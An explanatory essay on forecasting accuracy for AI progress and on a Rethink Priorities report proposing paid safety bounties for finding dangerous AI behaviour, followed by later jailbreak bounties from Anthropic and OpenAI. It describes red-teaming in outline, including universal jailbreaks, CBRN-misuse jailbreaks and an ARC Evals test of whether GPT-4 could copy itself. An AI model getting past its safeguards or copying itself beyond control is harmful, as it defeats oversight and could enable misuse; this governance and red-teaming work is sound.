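Some forecasts of AI were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters were predicting only about a year ahead and had recent results to work from, so their task was much easier than that of the 2016 respondents.

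### Short-run and long-run accuracy

Levermore had found no evidence either way on whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. He quoted a 2021 post by Dillon, who noted some evidence that forecasting skill carries over between topics and thought this might be a reason to expect it to carry over to longer time ranges. Levermore also pointed to data that Dillon and a blogger called niplav had collected on accuracy at different time ranges, and wasn't sure why nobody had yet used it to answer the question. His publications page at Rethink Priorities lists no separate study of the question.

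Pooling all the forecasts and comparing the average score at each time range can mislead, because people ask different questions about the near and the distant future. Suppose that the ten-year questions are mostly about events with a 5% chance, and the one-year questions are mostly about close elections. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.05 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, and would therefore appear to be better at forecasting ten years ahead than one year ahead.

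Comparing forecasts that people made at different times on the *same* question avoids this problem and shows how quickly accuracy falls the further ahead people forecast. It doesn't show whether the people who do best at short range also do best at long range, which is what Levermore wanted to know. Answering that requires forecasts from the same people at both ranges.

The 2022 tournament collected exactly that, but its long-range questions run to 2100 and nobody can score them yet. The institute could still compare forecasters' short-range accuracy with their views about the long-term risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So even if forecasting skill does carry over to long-range questions, readers can't use short-range scores to decide between the optimists and the pessimists.

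Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed since the tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives tournament medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts, only nine of whom answered. In the 2026 panel, which used its own definition and asked people to assume that such AI arrives before 2100, superforecasters said 2047 and experts 2050. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than the experts had, now expect advanced AI slightly earlier than the experts do. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to use them to study how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over five to eight years.

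## Safety bounties and other governance work

In his report for Rethink Priorities on paying outsiders to find dangerous behaviour in AI systems, Levermore concluded that a trial was probably worth the time and money for organisations that want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. He was not confident that such payments would remain worthwhile as AI became more capable.

Safety bounties are based on bug bounties in computer security. A company that runs a bug bounty sets a budget and decides which of its systems hackers may test. A hacker who finds a flaw reports what it is, how serious it is and how to reproduce it, and the company pays once its developers have confirmed it. In a safety bounty, the participants, whom Levermore calls hunters, try to get an AI model to do something it shouldn't, rather than break into the company's computers. They earn money for each finding instead of a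 salary.

Levermore interviewed eleven experts, including staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, Alex Rice of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, and Hjalmar Wijk of ARC Evals, now called METR. He also drew on two earlier proposals: a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, which argued for bounties on bias and safety problems, and a 2022 Algorithmic Justice League report on algorithmic harms.

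### The case for a trial

Levermore expected little from any single submission, but thought there would be benefits from having many of them and from the people who sent them in. A company could see which kinds of attack turn up most often and defend against those first. Public examples of AI going wrong might persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously. Bounties could also identify talented testers whom companies or auditors might later hire. Bounty hunters also have less reason to go easy on a company than its own employees do, which Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR AI, considered one of the largest benefits.

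As evidence that people would take part, Levermore says that bug bounties attract "roughly one participant per $50 of prize money". In 2021 companies paid about $57 million in prizes through HackerOne, which had about a million registered accounts, or $57 per account. But this divides one year's payments by accounts opened over many years. Dividing the year's payments by the year's new accounts better measures the cost of attracting one more person. HackerOne gained about 400,000 accounts in 2021, so the cost was about $140 each. Levermore's figures for 2019 and 2020 give almost the same result.

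Levermore also notes that fewer than 1% of HackerOne accounts had ever earned a cash prize. If that was true in 2021, fewer than 10,000 people shared the $57 million, an average of more than $5,700 each. HackerOne's surveys repeatedly found that its users cared more about learning new skills than about money, so most may not have joined for the prizes. Bounties may still be good value, but the $50 figure is the cost per registered account, not per skilled tester.

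The closest AI programme to a safety bounty that Levermore found was OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest. OpenAI asked the public for feedback on problematic outputs, and an internal panel awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for OpenAI's models. The contest drew 1,500 entries, so the prizes came to about $7 per entry. One researcher told Levermore that no entry gave OpenAI's researchers a valuable new insight, though some added examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design, and would in future require each entrant to submit several examples of the same flaw.

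This is one person's opinion of one contest, and OpenAI put little effort into the contest. Staff spent about two days on the prize criteria and a few more on judging. Levermore estimates that the contest took between a hundredth and a tenth of the time OpenAI spent on outside testing of GPT-4. The poor yield is therefore weak evidence against bounties in general. There was little other evidence, since the only other company Levermore knew to have run a bounty for AI harms was Twitter, whose bounty was for bias.

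He still expected safety bounties to be less successful than bug bounties. A software company can often patch a bug quickly, which rewards the hunter and makes the programme's success easy to measure. Many flaws in an AI model can't be fixed until a later version. The harm from these flaws also often falls on people outside the company, so the company has less financial reason to pay for their discovery.

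### Choices for the organiser

Levermore considered the prize criteria the most important choice. People who had run AI prizes told him that precise criteria attract more talented entrants, who are willing to spend longer on the problem. But precise criteria are hard to write for dangerous behaviour, and demanding ones exclude most of the public. A judging panel is easier to set up, but established researchers are less likely to trust it, and judges from an AI company may be biased. Gleave suggested a compromise in which hunters propose a problem they think they can demonstrate, and the organiser agrees on a price before they do the work.

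The choice of organiser also affects what hunters can test. An AI company can give them deeper access to its models and discuss their findings with them directly. An independent organisation is more neutral, but it needs donations, and without the company's agreement its hunters could lose their accounts for misusing the model. Governments may find it easier to win companies' trust and have a democratic mandate to decide which risks are acceptable, but Levermore expected them to have less expertise in AI safety.

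Most hunters would use a model through the same website or programming interface as any customer. Some could get deeper access, which might let them see the model's internal activity or train it further. Levermore thought deeper access would produce better findings, but would also cost more and increase the risk of leaks, including leaks of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned).

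Levermore wanted organisers to publish every submission that was safe to release, and to announce this policy before the contest began. He expected companies to prefer secrecy once they had seen the results. OpenAI had not published any of the entries to its contest.

He combined these choices into three main models, which he recommended in the order shown here.

| | Evals bounty | Company panel | Invited hunters |
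|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a prize | A dangerous capability that professional testers had not found | A problem that a panel of experts considers important | A broad range of findings, partly at the judges' discretion |
| Who runs it | An evals group, a new organisation or a bounty platform | The AI company, perhaps with a platform | The AI company or a third party |
| Who can enter | Anyone | Anyone | About 20 vetted people |
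| Access | Public | Public | Private systems and extra tools |
| What is published | Everything judged safe | Everything judged safe | Everything judged safe, or nothing |
| Largest prize | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected spending | $500,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 |
| Stated staff time | 4 months | 1.5 months | 4 months |

In the evals bounty, a group such as ARC Evals would decide which capabilities count as dangerous and pay anyone who got a model to demonstrate one. Levermore preferred this bounty because its precise criteria and large prizes would attract skilled people, and because AI safety organisations could run it without waiting for the AI companies. He still recommended asking the companies to cooperate first, since running a bounty on a model without its developer's agreement could damage trust.

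The $1 million top prize is a rough guess. Another researcher had suggested $10 million for a pilot prize in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Levermore divided this by ten because he thought a newly discovered capability was worth less. He expected nobody to win the top prize, and his budget depends on this because he allowed only $500,000 for all prizes.

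Some of Levermore's staff estimates also don't match the tasks he lists. He estimates 1.5 months for the company panel, but its tasks add up to one month. He estimates four months for the invited hunters, but their tasks add up to six. His summary gives a range of one to six months, which matches the lists. Inviting hunters would therefore take the most work of the three options, largely because of recruitment and background checks. He based that option partly on Hack the Pentagon, a US Defense Department programme that cost about $75,000.

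### Risks and the yearly review

Levermore thought a trial was unlikely to cause a catastrophe with the AI systems of 2023. The main drawbacks were the time it would take organisers and the possible loss of public warnings. Users who found alarming behaviour often posted it online, and a bounty with a secrecy rule would pay them to keep it private. Akash Wasil gave him the example of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange behaviour users had publicised in early 2023. Wasil thought the episode did very little harm and led policymakers to consult AI safety researchers.

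Other risks increase as models improve. ARC Evals had used a virtual environment to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself. A careless bounty hunter might try the same test on the open internet, or test a model's skill at phishing by sending fraudulent emails to real people. Levermore therefore wanted teams that develop evals to help organise any bounty for dangerous capabilities.

Hunters might also share techniques that criminals could use. Wijk wanted someone to explore this concern more seriously. Rice was less worried, arguing that well-resourced people with bad intentions would find the weaknesses anyway, so it was better for well-intentioned people to find them first. He also said that people who learn ethical hacking very rarely turn to crime. Rice knows bug bounties well, but his company earns money from them. His first argument is also strongest when people can fix a weakness soon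 after finding it, which Levermore pointed out is less likely with AI models.

To manage these risks, Levermore proposed that organisers review each year whether AI progress had made bounties more dangerous and how much access they could still safely give hunters. They should stop offering bounties if the risk became too high. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and that it would depend on progress in securing AI systems. He also expected bounties to become less useful as a source of talent as AI grew more capable.

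He did not set a level of risk at which a programme should end, so the organisers would have to judge their own programme, which they might have reasons to continue. An outside reviewer or a threshold agreed beforehand would make the review stronger.

### Bounties since 2023

AI companies have since adopted safety bounties, mainly to test safeguards against misuse of their models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many topics. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering rewards for universal jailbreaks to find and fix them, as it explained in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The top reward was $15,000, and participants could test the safeguards before their public release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"*.

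Anthropic ran a second programme in May 2025 and raised the top reward to $25,000. It invited the earlier participants back to test an unreleased system, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. This time it was looking for jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes.

Other large companies offered less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* compared seven AI companies in July 2025. DeepSeek had no bounty of this kind. Google paid for several types of attack on its models but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta paid only for privacy and security problems.

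OpenAI expanded its bounties in 2026. On 25 March OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities. A month later it opened a programme for biological risks, with entry by application. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak worked on all five of its test questions, and smaller awards at the company's discretion. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the biological programme would become ongoing and private, and doubled its top reward to $50,000.

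The biological programme and Anthropic's bounties combine parts of Levermore's models. They have narrow criteria, like his evals bounty, but a company runs them and chooses who takes part, as it could with his invited hunters. The rewards are well below the $100,000 he suggested for invited hunters. Under OpenAI's April terms, any reward for people who succeeded only partly or weren't first was at the company's discretion, which brings back some of the uncertainty he thought discouraged skilled people.

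None of these programmes is the kind he ranked first, an evals bounty in which an outside organisation sets the thresholds. A jailbreak bounty tests whether safeguards can stop a model from giving dangerous help, while an evals bounty tests what the model can do, including tasks it isn't meant to refuse.

One of Levermore's contacts had predicted part of this outcome, arguing that companies already had enough reason to run bounties against misuse, so independent researchers and donors didn't need to. Levermore partly agreed, but expected companies to invest less than would be best for society, and to have even less incentive to look for models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The bounties for biological and other weapons risks fit his expectation, since they all target misuse by people.

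*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the companies' restrictions on their bounty programmes. OpenAI's biological bounty and Anthropic's current programme, with a top reward of $35,000, both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic admits only people with relevant experience. The post also objects to short entry periods, such as about a week for Anthropic's May 2025 programme, and to the lack of transparency about which reports companies accept. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was still taking applications in July 2025, so it may have kept recruiting for later rounds.

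Some of these restrictions are reasonable when the subject is biological weapons, and Levermore's own plan for invited hunters included background checks and non-disclosure agreements. But requiring experience makes a bounty less useful for finding unknown talent, which was one of his main reasons for running one. Secrecy about results is harder to justify, because a company could publish how many people took part, how many reports it accepted and how much it paid without revealing any technique. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether the newer bounties find more than OpenAI's 2022 contest did.

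### Public attitudes and international standards

Levermore has no known publications on public attitudes to AI or on international AI standards, and none from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.
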